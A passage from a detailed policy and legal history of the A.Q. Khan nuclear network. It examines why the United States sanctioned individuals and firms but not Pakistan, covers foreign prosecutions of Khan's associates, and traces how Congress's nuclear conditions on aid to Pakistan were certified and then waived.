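According to the letter, the ISI had also tried to kill the North Korean envoy, General Kang, and had shot his wife by mistake. The analyst took this as a sign that part of the military opposed Khan's trade. The usual conjecture, according to the Washington Institute, was that the ISI killed her because it suspected her of telling Western intelligence about the two countries' dealings. If so, the killing was meant to keep those dealings secret.

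### Khan's confession and his retraction

Khan's televised statement was more limited than Pakistan's use of it suggested. Khan (2004), in *[E]rrors of judgment related to unauthorised proliferation activities*, admitted that the sales were "inevitably initiated at my behest" and said his subordinates had followed his instructions. He denied that there was "ever any kind of authorisation for these activities by the government", but he did not deny that officers had known about the sales or taken money for them.

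Khan withdrew that denial in 2008. In May he told The Guardian that he had not confessed voluntarily and that others had given him the text. In July he told the Associated Press that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, and that Musharraf must have consented. At the time, Khan was still under house arrest and wanted to clear his name, and Musharraf had lost much of his power.

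The confession is good evidence that Khan sold the technology, because it damaged him and because Libya and Iran confirmed much of it. But he made it in government custody, a day before his pardon, so it is weak evidence that the state was innocent. His 2008 accusations against the military were not new, though they could still be false. He had already accused the military privately in the 2003 letter to his wife, and reportedly in an 11-page account for Pakistani investigators in 2004, which named Karamat.

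Khan's specific claims were more useful because investigators could check them. Pakistani officials said they had found no trace of the North Korean money in Karamat's accounts. This does not refute Khan, who said the money was for secret army funds. Checking those funds would have required the army to disclose its own financial records.

### How scholars and the Bush administration judged it

In 2007 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, published a detailed study of the network, edited by Fitzpatrick. Presenting it to Congress, Fitzpatrick (2007) said in *Nuclear Black Markets* that Khan's actions "blurred the lines" between private crime and state-authorised activity. In 2011 he told the Post that Khan was not the only person who had profited.

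Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, treated the transfers as deliberate state assistance in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010). He argued that states are more willing to spread nuclear technology when they cannot project military power over the recipient and when the recipient's bomb would constrain a common enemy. Beg's alleged plan for an alliance against American power fits this theory well, but the transfers to Libya do not, because the strongest evidence there is of a profit motive. A theory of why Pakistan might have wanted to help also cannot establish who approved a particular shipment.

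Feroz Hassan Khan, a former officer of the Strategic Plans Division, gave more weight to the freedom and secrecy that A.Q. Khan had enjoyed and abused. His history of the programme, *Eating Grass* (2012), drew on inside knowledge, but he had served in the division that took control of it. The two scholars disagree partly about facts and partly about how many senior officials must consent before a sale counts as an act of the state.

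The Bush administration did not have to settle that dispute. It maintained that there was no evidence that top Pakistani officials were "complicit in or approved of" Khan's activities, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December 2004 Powell indicated that the administration accepted Musharraf's statement that he had not known of those activities. Yet in February Musharraf had said that he had long suspected Khan. The administration's position did not address whether top officials had suspected Khan or been negligent, or what brigadiers at KRL or retired army chiefs had known. Whether their conduct would count as the state's under American sanctions law was a separate question.

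The formula also depended on how thoroughly Washington had investigated. After Musharraf made Karamat ambassador to the United States in 2004, American officials examined reports that Karamat had arranged the sale of nuclear equipment for cash. According to several of them, the inquiry was inconclusive because Karamat denied the allegation and they could not question Khan.

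## Why were people and firms sanctioned but not Pakistan?

American law provided for sanctions on a state that spread enrichment technology, but only after the president made a formal finding against it. Bush never made that finding against Pakistan over Khan's sales. He had also waived the main penalties in September 2001, so Pakistan would probably have kept its aid even after a finding about the centrifuges. A finding about the bomb design that reached Libya could have brought heavy penalties, but the State Department concluded that the Pakistani government had no part in that transfer. In January 2009 the United States sanctioned 13 people and three companies.

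### The laws that could reach a state

Congress wrote the main penalties in the 1970s and moved them into the Arms Export Control Act in 1994. Carter applied one of them, the Symington Amendment, to Pakistan in 1979. Now Section 101 of the act, it appears in the U.S. Code as *Nuclear enrichment transfers* and bars U.S. economic aid, military aid, military training and military credits to "any country which the President determines delivers nuclear enrichment equipment, materials, or technology" to another. The ban does not apply if, before the delivery, the two countries agreed to put the equipment under multilateral management and the recipient agreed to IAEA safeguards on the equipment and on all its nuclear facilities.

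Section 102, formerly the Glenn Amendment, covers plutonium reprocessing, nuclear tests and the transfer of weapons. According to the U.S. Code's *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, one clause applies to a country that gives a state without nuclear weapons a bomb component or secret information about a bomb's design. The president must judge the item important to making a bomb, and the supplying country must have known that the recipient wanted it for that purpose. Centrifuges fall outside this clause because they make the explosive material and are not part of the weapon. In addition to the penalties in section 101, the United States must end arms sales to a sanctioned country, stop American banks from lending to its government except for food, and oppose loans to it from international financial institutions.

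Neither section takes effect until the president makes a determination, a formal finding that the facts meet the terms of the law. Neither sets a deadline or requires him to look for evidence. A determination can be quick when the state has plainly acted. Clinton signed one on 30 May 1998, two days after Pakistan's first nuclear test. In Khan's case, Bush would first have had to decide whether the Pakistani state had acted at all.

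### The waivers already in place

Section 101 contains a waiver, but Pakistan did not fit its conditions. The president must certify to Congress that ending aid would seriously harm vital American interests, and he must have reliable assurances that the country "will not acquire or develop nuclear weapons or assist other nations in doing so". After its 1998 nuclear tests, Pakistan could not honestly have promised not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons.

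Congress avoided the problem in October 1999 with section 9001 of a defence spending law, which allowed the president to waive, for India and Pakistan only, any sanction in section 101 or 102, the Pressler Amendment and a related restriction on export credit. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* describes this power as indefinite. To lift the restrictions on arms sales and sensitive exports, the president also had to certify that applying them would not serve national security. Bush issued the waiver and the certification on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington. His order, reproduced in JURIST's *Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, covered "any sanction contained in section 101 or 102" that earlier orders had not lifted.

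The waiver would end if Pakistan tested another nuclear device or did anything else that required the president to report to Congress under the part of section 102 that covers bombs and bomb designs. Delivering centrifuges did not require such a report. Khan had sold both centrifuges and a bomb design, and the design sale carried a much greater legal risk for Pakistan.

### Applying section 101 to Khan's sales

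On the known facts, most of the requirements of section 101 were easy to meet.

| Requirement | Facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment equipment, materials or technology | Centrifuges, parts and drawings | Yes |
| Delivery to another country | Iran and Libya; Musharraf admitted North Korea in 2006 | Yes |
| On or after 4 August 1977 | Known deliveries began in the late 1980s | Yes |
| No prior agreement on multilateral management and safeguards | Iran and Libya had safeguards agreements but hid the equipment; nobody arranged multilateral management | Yes |
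| A country made the delivery | The head of a state laboratory sold the goods; the government denied approving it | **Disputed** |
| The president made a determination | Bush made none | No |

The analysis stopped at the fifth requirement. Because it saw no evidence against top officials, the administration treated the sales as the work of private individuals. It published no legal reasoning under section 101.

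The wording of section 101 gives some support to the opposite view. It does not mention senior officials, approval or knowledge. By contrast, the bomb-design clause requires the supplying country to know what the information is for, and the export-credit law applies to a country that "willfully" helps another to get a bomb. Without such a requirement in section 101, a president could reasonably have found that Pakistan delivered centrifuges when the head of its own laboratory shipped them from state stock. Khan was a senior public employee during the sales to Iran and the first deliveries to Libya.

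The wording of the law also gives the administration an argument. In another part of section 102, on illegal exports from the United States, Congress wrote that an export by a person acting "on behalf of or in the interests of" a country counts as that country's export. Section 101 has no such rule, which suggests that an individual's sale does not automatically count as a delivery by his country. It is odd to say that a government delivered what an employee stole from its laboratory. Many of the later parts for Libya also came from Malaysia and other countries rather than Pakistan.

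Neither argument is decisive, and the law left the choice to the president. The finding about top officials was therefore defensible under section 101, but the text did not require it. A president who wanted to hold Pakistan responsible could have relied on the laboratory's conduct.

Such a finding would probably not have stopped the aid. As worded, the 2001 waiver already covered any section 101 penalty. The State Department later described section 9001 more narrowly, as a power over sanctions "then imposed". That might mean a new violation needed a new waiver, but Bush could have signed one the same day. Squassoni wrote in 2006 that the nuclear sanctions had all been waived after September 2001 and were unlikely to return without significant evidence of government involvement.

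Although the finding would have had few practical consequences, Bush did not make it, most likely for political reasons. The United States would have been formally declaring that its ally Pakistan had supplied Iran with enrichment technology, just as Congress was voting on a $3 billion aid package for Pakistan. It would also have been hard to explain why Pakistan was responsible for the centrifuges but not for the bomb design.

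### The bomb design and a private warning

The bomb documents sold to Libya came much closer to triggering the severe penalties, because Libya was a state without nuclear weapons and the documents' purpose was unmistakable. The remaining question was again whether Pakistan, as a country, had transferred them.

The State Department did consider whether Pakistan's government should be sanctioned. On 9 January 2009 it sent the American embassy in Islamabad a secret cable, *Pre-Notification of Sanctions* (2009), which WikiLeaks later published. The cable instructed diplomats to tell Pakistan that the department had looked carefully at the transfer of weapon designs to Libya, had concluded that the government "was not involved", and so had not recommended sanctions on the state. Diplomats were also to warn that Pakistan could face "much more severe penalties" if evidence of government involvement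 emerged. An attached legal note explained that the waiver would then end and "all the nuclear-related sanctions in place in the 1990s" would return.

Bush would have had little control over what followed such a finding. Section 102 let him block the new penalties by certifying that they would seriously harm vital American interests. But the old penalties for the 1998 test would have returned when the waiver ended, and he would have needed a joint resolution of Congress to lift them. He also could not delegate the finding to an official.

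This gave both governments a reason not to pursue the question. Pakistan stood to lose its aid, its arms purchases and American support for international loans if Khan or an officer gave credible evidence that the state had approved the transfer to Libya, so it had a strong incentive to keep Khan away from foreign investigators, whatever the truth was. Washington risked losing a partner in the war in Afghanistan. The department reached its conclusion without any American having questioned Khan, and in the same cable it told its press officers to say that the United States did "not need direct access" to him.

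The public answer was also weaker than the private one. If asked whether the Pakistani government had been involved or had known, press officers were to say that Pakistan had "assured us it had nothing to do with the network" and that "we have no information to refute this". The private message about the Libyan transfer was that the United States had concluded the government was not involved.

### The penalty on KRL in March 2003

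The Bush administration had already sanctioned Khan's old laboratory, KRL, once, but for buying missiles. On 24 March 2003 it imposed two-year sanctions on KRL and its North Korean supplier, Changgwang Sinyong Corporation. Arms Control Today's *North Korea, Pakistani Lab Sanctioned for Proliferation* reported that the goods were Category 1 items under an international agreement on missile exports, a class that includes complete long-range missiles.

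On 1 April 2003, ten months before Khan confessed, the State Department corrected some early news reports that the penalty was for nuclear trade. Its deputy spokesman, Philip Reeker, said that the sanctions "do not pertain to any other activity, including nuclear-related ones" (*U.S. Imposes Penalties on N. Korean, Pakistani Entities*, 2003). He repeated the administration's 12 March statement to Congress that the facts about a nuclear transfer to North Korea did not justify sanctions.

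The US sanctions over the missile deal covered North Korea's government but not Pakistan's. American missile law treats some governments with state-run economies as part of the company being punished, so the State Department's *Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions Against a North Korean Entity* (2003) extended the penalty to the North Korean government's work on missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft. The department penalised KRL under Executive Order 12938, a 1994 presidential order on weapons of mass destruction, and treated the laboratory as separate from Musharraf's government.

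The penalty on Khan Research Laboratories had almost no practical effect. An American official told Dawn that the laboratory "does not buy anything from the United States" and that aid and military sales to Pakistan would continue. A Pakistani spokesman also said the laboratory had no commercial links with American firms.

The case shows that Washington could penalise a Pakistani state laboratory without making any finding against the state. It could have used the same order against KRL for the centrifuge exports. The missile penalty expired in March 2005, more than a year after Khan's confession, and the department did not replace it. When the 2009 sanctions came out, officials prepared to say "I can't comment on individual decisions" if asked why KRL was not on the list.

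### The notice of January 2009

The State Department announced the Khan sanctions on 12 January 2009, eight days before Bush left office. They were among the last of nearly 300 penalties his administration imposed for weapons proliferation, according to Arms Control Today's *Bush Imposes Final Proliferation Sanctions*. The formal notice, *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), used two laws and two presidential orders, each with its own test and list of names.

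| Authority | Names | Conduct covered | Penalty | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act | 12 | Knowing and material help, through an export, towards a bomb or uninspected bomb material | No sales to the US government | At least 12 months |
| Export-Import Bank Act | 15 | Knowingly aiding or abetting a state to get uninspected bomb material | No official credit, guarantees or insurance for US exports to them | Until the US certifies to Congress that the help has stopped |
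| Executive Order 12938 | 16 | Material contribution to the spread of weapons of mass destruction | No sales to the US government, no US aid, no exports to the United States | Two years |
| Executive Order 13382 | 10 | Material contribution to such weapons, or a risk of one | Property under US jurisdiction frozen | Until lifted |

The longest list shows how international the network was, with four Turkish names, three Pakistani, two British, two German, two Malaysian, one Swiss, one Sri Lankan and one South African. The Pakistanis were Khan, Mohammed Farooq and Muhammad Nasim ud Din. One of the Malaysians, Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain, ran the parent company of SCOPE, the Malaysian factory. The department put Zain on the first list in the table, which required a finding that he had acted knowingly, even though the Malaysian police had believed that SCOPE's managers were unwitting.

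The department refused to explain why the lists differed, but the wording of the laws suggests a reason for one difference. Gotthard Lerch, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges are listed under the Export-Import Bank Act but not under the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act, which requires an export. All three had worked on equipment built in South Africa for Libya's enrichment plant, and police seized it there in 2004 before anyone could ship it. The Export-Import Bank Act is broader and fits them better, because a person can aid a project without completing an export.

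Several known participants were missing from the sanctions list. The department prepared answers to questions about the Tinners, the Dutch supplier Henk Slebos and the network's firms in the United Arab Emirates. It said only that it had not penalised companies that no longer existed. If asked whether it had spared the Tinners because they were American spies, the department was to reply, "We have no comment."

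### What the penalties did

Three of the four penalties had little practical effect. Khan was not selling goods to the American government or applying for American aid, and he was unlikely to want government credit to buy American exports. The Turkish and South African companies might have lost some business, but the department did not suggest that any of them depended on the American market.

The asset freeze under Executive Order 13382 was potentially more serious. It covered property in the United States and property held by Americans anywhere, and it barred Americans from dealing with the people named. It might also make hidden money harder to move through banks that deal in dollars. But a freeze works only on assets that a bank or government can identify, and Pakistan had said in 2004 that it could not find Khan's accounts. The freeze did not apply to Nasim ud Din, the two Malaysians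 or the three companies.

The department had prepared an answer to the suggestion that the sanctions were "really toothless", which was that they signalled American opposition, exposed those involved and deterred others. Exposure had some value against the lesser-known suppliers, since a bank or customer could now find their names and passport numbers in an official notice. It added little in Khan's case, because he had already confessed on television. The sanctions were also a weak deterrent, because anyone considering a similar trade could see that the penalty came years after the sales and that the chief seller had kept his money.

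### Why it took five years

Officials attributed the delay to the large volume of information from many countries and to evidence that kept arriving as other governments finished their investigations and trials. The officials also thought it important to penalise the whole group at once.

These reasons are plausible for the lesser-known suppliers. South African and German courts convicted three of the people on the list between September 2007 and October 2008. But the reasons do not explain the delay over Khan, who had confessed in February 2004. The department already had Executive Order 12938, which it had used against his laboratory the year before. Executive Order 13382, the basis for the asset freeze, dates from June 2005. The department could have named Khan, Farooq and Tahir early and added the others later.

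Pakistani politics may better explain the timing. Musharraf resigned in August 2008, so by January 2009 the sanctions could no longer embarrass him. Khan was also trying to get out of house arrest, and the department had prepared an answer to reports that Pakistan was easing his restrictions. There is no direct evidence that either consideration determined the date. The announcement also carried little risk for the outgoing administration, because its successors would have to deal with any Pakistani reaction.

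### "No sanctions were imposed on governments"

The State Department took care to keep the penalties from offending allies. In *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), a cable to every American embassy and consulate, it told diplomats to emphasise that "no sanctions were imposed on governments" and that the decision reflected the "diverse and global nature of the network". Diplomats in Islamabad were to notify the foreign ministry and the military's Strategic Plans Division in advance, present the sanctions as the end of an automatic legal review, and applaud Pakistan for continuing to restrict Khan's movements.

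Reporters were likely to ask why no country was on the list, and the suggested reply was that the laws and orders being used "do not target countries". This was misleading about the Export-Import Bank Act. One clause of the bank's charter, as published by the Export-Import Bank (2019), covers any person who helps a state without nuclear weapons acquire a bomb or uninspected bomb material. The clause before it covers any country that has willfully done the same since June 1994. The department had used the clause on persons but not the one on countries, which the 2001 waiver covered in any case.

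The charter also exempts a person from the ban on credit if that person's own government has taken "specific and effective actions, including appropriate penalties". Pakistan could have sought this exemption for Khan by citing his years of house arrest, but his pardon would have weakened the case.

### Trials in other countries

The State Department said in January 2009 that many of Khan's associates were in custody, on trial or already convicted (*Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities*, 2009). Foreign courts did more to punish the network than American sanctions did, but most of their sentences were light.

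| Country | Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser, German engineer | Pleaded guilty in 2007; 18 years, suspended |
| South Africa | Daniel Geiges, Swiss engineer | Pleaded guilty in 2008; 13 years, suspended |
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch, German engineer | Convicted in 2008; five and a half years, less time in custody |
| Switzerland | Urs, Marco and Friedrich Tinner | Convicted in 2012; 50, 41 and 24 months, with no further time in prison |
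| Malaysia | Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir | No trial; held from 2004 to 2008 |

Johan Meyer's company, Tradefin Engineering, had built the equipment for Libya. South African prosecutors dropped the charges against Meyer in return for his evidence, but Tradefin was still put on the American sanctions list. In Germany, judges halted Lerch's first trial in 2006 because of concerns that prosecutors had withheld evidence, and he was convicted only at a second trial in Stuttgart.

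In each case, prosecutors could try only the part of the business that touched their country's territory. The witnesses who knew all of it were out of reach, because Khan was in Pakistan and Tahir was detained in Malaysia. Some of the best documents had passed through intelligence agencies that did not want to discuss them in court. Prosecutors therefore had good reasons to accept a guilty plea and a suspended sentence. Malaysia never tried Tahir, so no court tested his evidence.

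### The Karni case

American prosecutors moved much faster against a different smuggling ring that bought American goods for Pakistan. In January 2004, American authorities arrested Asher Karni, a former Israeli officer who traded from Cape Town, at Denver airport. He had arranged to send 66 triggered spark gaps to Islamabad. These high-speed switches can detonate a nuclear weapon, but hospitals also use them in machines that break up kidney stones.

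In the Congressional Research Service's account, a French company and the American manufacturer, PerkinElmer, both refused to sell Karni the switches without proof of an export licence, so he bought them through a New Jersey company, Giza Technologies. Exporters could send such goods to South Africa without a licence because it belonged to the NSG, so the shipment left the United States addressed to a South African hospital. Karni's company received it and sent it on to Pakistan. The recipient there was the "AJKMC Lithography Aid Society". "Lithography", a printing process, seems to have been a mistake for lithotripsy, the kidney stone treatment. The society was apparently a cover address for a businessman named Humayun Khan, who was no relation to A.Q. Khan.

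American agents had been watching, and PerkinElmer had disabled the switches at their request. Karni pleaded guilty to five felonies in September 2004 and was later sentenced to three years in prison. In April 2005 a grand jury in Washington indicted Humayun Khan. He faced up to 35 years in prison if convicted but remained free in Pakistan.

In this case, the goods came from the United States, which gave American courts clear jurisdiction, and agents had followed the shipment from the factory. Prosecutors had neither advantage against A.Q. Khan. Humayun Khan's company had long-standing ties to Pakistan's military and nuclear establishment, but investigators reportedly could not connect the government directly to the order. Some officials suspected that the military figures behind the order had also worked with A.Q. Khan. The State Department reportedly kept American investigators from going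 to Pakistan to find out more. Unnamed officials blamed a "tug-of-war" between law enforcement agencies and policymakers who thought Pakistan too important to embarrass.

Powell said in January 2005 that Washington had presented evidence to Pakistan's leaders, and the administration had made high-level requests to Musharraf for help. But some senior officials complained that it had not made those requests forcefully or in public.

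The blocked trip mattered because of section 102's rule on illegal exports. If Humayun Khan was acting for Pakistan, the law would have counted his purchase as Pakistan's own. The switches did not work, but even an attempt counted. The president would still have had to find that Pakistan meant to use the switches in a bomb, and the 2001 waiver would have protected its aid. Unlike the centrifuge sales, this case did not depend on whether a top official had approved the deal. Investigators needed only to show whom Humayun Khan was buying for, which they could best find out in Islamabad.

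## What conditions did Congress put on aid to Pakistan?

In 2004 and 2005 some members of Congress tried to make aid or arms sales depend on American access to Khan, but their bills failed. In 2009 Congress passed a weaker condition, which Pakistan could meet by supplying information instead of access. The secretary of state certified in March 2011 that Pakistan had met the condition, but the Obama administration never published the evidence. The administration waived the condition in each of the next two fiscal years.

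### The early bills

When Congress approved the first year of the $3 billion aid package in 2004, it revised an existing requirement that the administration report to it on nuclear proliferation in South Asia. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress did not make the aid depend on anything Pakistan did about the Khan network.

That July, Tom Lantos proposed a stronger measure, the Nuclear Black Market Elimination Act. It called for sanctions unless the president certified that Pakistan had disclosed what it knew and given full access to the suspects, including Khan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pakistan Introduces Export Control Bill*. Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, defended Pakistan, and the bill did not become law.

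Two more bills followed in 2005. S. 12, introduced in the Senate in January, would have barred military and economic aid unless the president certified that none of it would reach anyone "opposing or undermining" American efforts against nuclear proliferation. Pakistan could have met this condition by keeping American funds away from Khan's associates, without answering any questions about them. The bill went to the Foreign Relations Committee and did not become law.

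The House bill, H.R. 1553, was much harsher. Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Pakistan Proliferation Accountability Act of 2005* on 12 April, 18 days after the administration announced that it would sell Pakistan F-16 fighters. With a few exceptions, it would have stopped all military aid and arms sales until the president certified that:

- Pakistan had given the United States "unrestricted opportunities to interview" Khan;
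- Pakistan had met the IAEA's requests for documents, equipment and access to people;
- the United States had established the full scope of the network and any connection to al-Qaeda;
- the United States and the IAEA had confirmed that the network was completely dismantled.

The bill contained no waiver. Pakistan could have met the first two conditions on its own, but the others depended on what American investigators found. Even if Khan had talked for a month, a cautious president might have been unable to certify that nothing was left of a network spread over a dozen countries. Pakistan would then have given up Khan without receiving the aircraft, so the bill gave it little reason to cooperate. Rediff's *Bill to block F-16s to Pak in US Congress* (2005) presented the bill as an attempt to stop the sale, and Ackerman co-chaired the congressional caucus on India, which made it easy for Pakistanis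 to dismiss his motives. The House took no action in the following weeks, and the bill never became law.

The argument for using the F-16s as leverage was stronger. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that Pakistan badly wanted some weapons that had little to do with fighting al-Qaeda. Washington could withhold these without weakening the joint campaign, and supplying them would lead India to try to match them. The main objection was that if Musharraf believed Washington needed him more than he needed Washington, he could reduce his help against al-Qaeda until he got the aircraft. In December 2004, when he had not yet secured the F-16s, he had sounded less enthusiastic about using his troops to hunt for al-Qaeda. The researchers thought that his weakness at home might still give Washington the stronger position, and that a bargain would have the best chance if both sides kept it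 secret.

The administration may have struck such a bargain. Shortly before the F-16 announcement, Pakistan had said that it would let the IAEA examine centrifuge parts. When a reporter asked about the timing, a State Department briefer declined to discuss the details and said that Pakistan was "offering good cooperation". If the administration traded the aircraft for access to the parts, it got something useful to the inquiry into Iran but gave up its best means of asking for Khan.

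Congress could apply pressure without a new bill. Because Musharraf had taken power in a coup, aid to Pakistan required an exemption that Congress renewed each year and could have refused. Congress could also have blocked the F-16 sale by joint resolution, but it would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Because Pakistan was now a major non-NATO ally, Congress would have had only 15 days to act after formal notice.

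After the Democrats won control of both houses in the 2006 elections, the House passed a bill in January 2007 that would have required the president to identify countries that had cooperated with Khan's network and punish them (Dawn's *Another US bill may seek surrender of Dr Khan*). A separate bill contained a finding that blamed the Pakistani state by referring to "Pakistan's maintenance of a network" for nuclear proliferation. Dawn reported that this wording would worry Islamabad, which had helped expose the network after the United States assured it that Pakistan would not be blamed for one man's acts. Dawn named no source for that assurance, but if Washington gave it, it helps explain why the administration resisted such bills.

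In July 2007 Nicholas Burns, the under secretary of state for political affairs, told the Senate that he believed Khan's network had been "fundamentally dismantled" but could not rule out that part of it remained in Pakistan.

### How the 2009 condition became weaker

Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, welcomed the State Department's January 2009 sanctions on Khan and his associates, calling them "belated". He warned that equipment from the network might still be in circulation and that Congress should be ready to provide new legal powers (Indo-Asian News Service's *US Sanctions A.Q. Khan Network* (2009)). That spring his committee took up a bill to triple civilian aid to Pakistan.

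At the committee's session on 20 May, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, proposed an amendment that named Khan and asked Pakistan to monitor his movements. Berman refused it but accepted language requiring direct American access to "Pakistani nationals" involved in proliferation. McCaul's office claimed in *McCaul Amendment Gives U.S. Direct Access to Pakistani Nuclear Intelligence* (2009) that the official record would show the phrase meant Khan. Leaving out his name spared Pakistan some embarrassment but kept the demand for access.

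The *Enhanced Partnership with Pakistan Act of 2009*, often called Kerry-Lugar-Berman after its sponsors, became law on 15 October with a weaker demand than earlier versions of the bill. Section 203 required the secretary of state to certify each year that Pakistan was "continuing to cooperate" in breaking up the networks that supplied nuclear weapons programmes, "such as providing relevant information from or direct access to" Pakistanis linked to them.

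Three parts of this wording made the condition easy to meet. "Continuing" implied that Pakistan was already cooperating, so it only had to carry on as before. "Such as" made information and access only examples of cooperation, so the secretary of state could count other kinds of help instead. "Or" allowed Pakistan to send a summary of what Khan had said without giving American officials access to him, as it had done since 2004. The act also listed "full cooperation" on nuclear networks among the principles of the relationship, but did not make aid conditional on it.

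In the same certification, the secretary also had to find that Pakistan was making significant efforts against terrorist groups and that its security forces were not "materially and substantially subverting" politics or the courts. If Pakistan failed any of the three conditions, the secretary could not make the certification.

### The money it covered

The condition applied from fiscal year 2011 to fiscal year 2014, and only to what the act called security-related assistance. In practice this meant surplus American equipment and Foreign Military Financing, the grants Pakistan used to buy American weapons. From fiscal year 2012, the US government also needed the certification to offer or license sales of major defence equipment.

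The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, calculated how much money the conditions could affect. Its report *Pakistan Assistance* (2011) broke down the State Department's request for fiscal year 2012 as follows.

| Programme | Request | Needed the certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Military Financing | $350 million | Yes |
| Economic Support Fund | $1.36 billion | No |
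| Pakistan Counterinsurgency Capability Fund | $1.1 billion | No |
| Four smaller programmes, including police and military training | $155 million | No |

About 12 per cent of the request depended on the certification. The first version of the House bill, in April 2009, would also have covered the counterinsurgency fund, roughly quadrupling the sum at risk, but Congress took the fund out. The act also exempted the Pentagon's reimbursements to Pakistan for operations near the Afghan border, which had come to about $8.9 billion since fiscal year 2002. These exemptions protected the money most closely tied to the war, which Washington was least willing to withhold. The condition still had some force, because the grants it covered paid for equipment that Pakistan's generals wanted, such as F-16 upgrades, patrol aircraft and anti-tank missiles.

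The secretary could also waive the condition for a year if she found that a waiver was "important to the national security interests of the United States". She had to give Congress seven days' notice and her reasons, but the notice could be classified.

### The army's objection

On 7 October 2009, before President Obama had signed the act, the Pakistani army's senior commanders publicly expressed serious concern about clauses that they said affected national security. This was awkward for Pakistan's elected government, which wanted the money.

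Pakistanis had several reasons to object to the act. It promised to promote civilian control of the army, named Quetta and Muridke as places with terrorist bases, and raised the possibility that American officials would question Pakistani nuclear staff. McCaul's office had already announced that this last provision referred to Khan.

The sponsors tried to calm the dispute without changing the act's text. John Kerry, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Berman put a joint explanatory statement on the record. Kerr and Nikitin quote its assurances that the act was not meant to compromise Pakistan's sovereignty and that the United States would have no part in managing Pakistani officers' promotions. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, went further and claimed in an editorial that the act "places no conditions on the Government of Pakistan", only strict measures on the US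 executive branch.

VOA's claim was narrowly correct, because the law required a certification from the secretary of state and no action from Pakistan. But Pakistan would lose weapons grants if she could not make that certification, which most people would call a condition. The reassurances also left American officials in a weak position to demand an interview with Khan under the act, since they had just told Pakistanis that it required nothing of them.

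### The certification of March 2011

Hillary Clinton signed the first certification on 18 March 2011, more than five months into the fiscal year. Until then, the State Department could not release the year's military grants or another $50 million left over from 2010.

Her statement on the network repeated the words of the law almost exactly, including the phrase "relevant information from or direct access to". It therefore did not disclose whether Pakistan had provided information or access, whom it concerned, or when it was provided. The department sent Congress its justification on 29 March in a classified memorandum. The act required GAO to review the certification independently, and GAO also put its assessment of the evidence in a classified report. Its public report covered only the amount of money involved.

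The claim about nuclear cooperation was probably defensible under the loose wording of the act. Ellen Tauscher, the nominee for under secretary of state for arms control, had told senators in 2009 that the United States had learned a great deal about the network without seeing Khan. Olli Heinonen, who investigated the network for the IAEA, later said that Khan had answered some of his questions in writing "through secret channels". But this help came before the condition took effect, and there is no public evidence that Pakistan provided anything more to obtain the certification. Its Foreign Office had repeated in February 2009 that it considered the Khan investigation closed.

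The timing led some to suspect that other matters had decided the question. *Clinton certified Pak support 2 days after Davis' release* (Jha, 2011) reports that on 16 March, two days before the signature, Pakistan had released Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor who had shot two men dead in Lahore. That does not prove a trade, since officials must have been preparing the memorandum for some time. But it would have been hard to certify Pakistan's cooperation while an American was in a Pakistani jail, even though none of the three conditions mentioned such a case.

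### From certification to waiver

On 2 May 2011 American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, a Pakistani garrison town, and relations between the United States and Pakistan worsened sharply. Clinton did not certify Pakistan again when the new fiscal year began that October. The State Department office that licenses arms exports advised companies not to apply for licences to send major defence equipment to Pakistan (DDTC's *Notice to Exporters* (2011)).

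The department told Congress in August 2012 that it intended to waive the requirement, and it issued the waiver in mid-September, about two weeks before the fiscal year ended. The waiver also covered a similar certification in that year's appropriations act. Mutter reported on the foreign policy blog LobeLog that Clinton gave Congress her reasons in classified form. According to Dawn, the restrictions could have blocked $2 billion in aid, and the administration had declined for the first time to declare that Pakistan was making progress towards ending its alleged support for militants.

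This suggests that the obstacle was terrorism rather than Khan, whose network the State Department had described as "defunct" in March 2012. But because one certification covered three subjects, a single waiver covered all three, and Congress received no separate public finding on the network. The process began again in October 2012, and Deputy Secretary Thomas Nides signed another waiver on 15 February 2013, after which the department considered licence applications case by case (DDTC's *Notice to Exporters* (2013)).

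Congress kept a nuclear condition in later spending laws but changed its terms. The appropriations act for fiscal year 2016 made certain funds depend on the secretaries of state and defence certifying that Pakistan was "preventing the proliferation of nuclear-related material and expertise". This condition was aimed at future leaks and no longer required Pakistan to help with the old network, though it too could be waived.

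### Did the conditions change what Pakistan did?

The best case for the conditions is that they gave American diplomats a reason to keep raising the network when both governments would have preferred to drop it. The secretary of state had to certify Pakistan's cooperation, and cleared members of Congress and GAO auditors could check the certification against classified evidence. The requirement also delayed weapons grants and licences, for almost a year in fiscal year 2012. Pakistan's export record had also improved by then. It revised its export control lists in 2011, and the State Department reported in 2013 that there was "no indication" that its government had supplied nuclear weapons-related materials to others since 2004.

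The 2009 act probably deserves little of the credit for Pakistan's export controls, because Pakistan had passed its main law on them in September 2004 and issued the first control lists a year later. Lantos's bill was pending in Congress while Pakistan's parliament was considering that law, so the threat of a condition may have had more effect than the one Congress eventually passed. Pakistan also had strong reasons of its own to stop another scientist from selling its secrets.

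The public record shows no change regarding Khan himself, yet the United States certified Pakistan in 2011 and issued waivers afterwards. The delay in 2012 had more to do with bin Laden and the war in Afghanistan than with nuclear proliferation. Unless the classified memoranda contain evidence of new disclosures, the nuclear condition led to little besides certifications and waivers.

Every law that tied aid to nuclear cooperation allowed a waiver, but Congress set a stricter condition for action against the Haqqani network, an Afghan insurgent group based in Pakistan. For fiscal year 2015, it made $300 million of Pakistan's military reimbursements depend on such action and did not let the administration waive the requirement. In 2016 the defence secretary declined to certify that Pakistan had done enough, and Pakistan lost the money.

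## What new rules came out of the affair?

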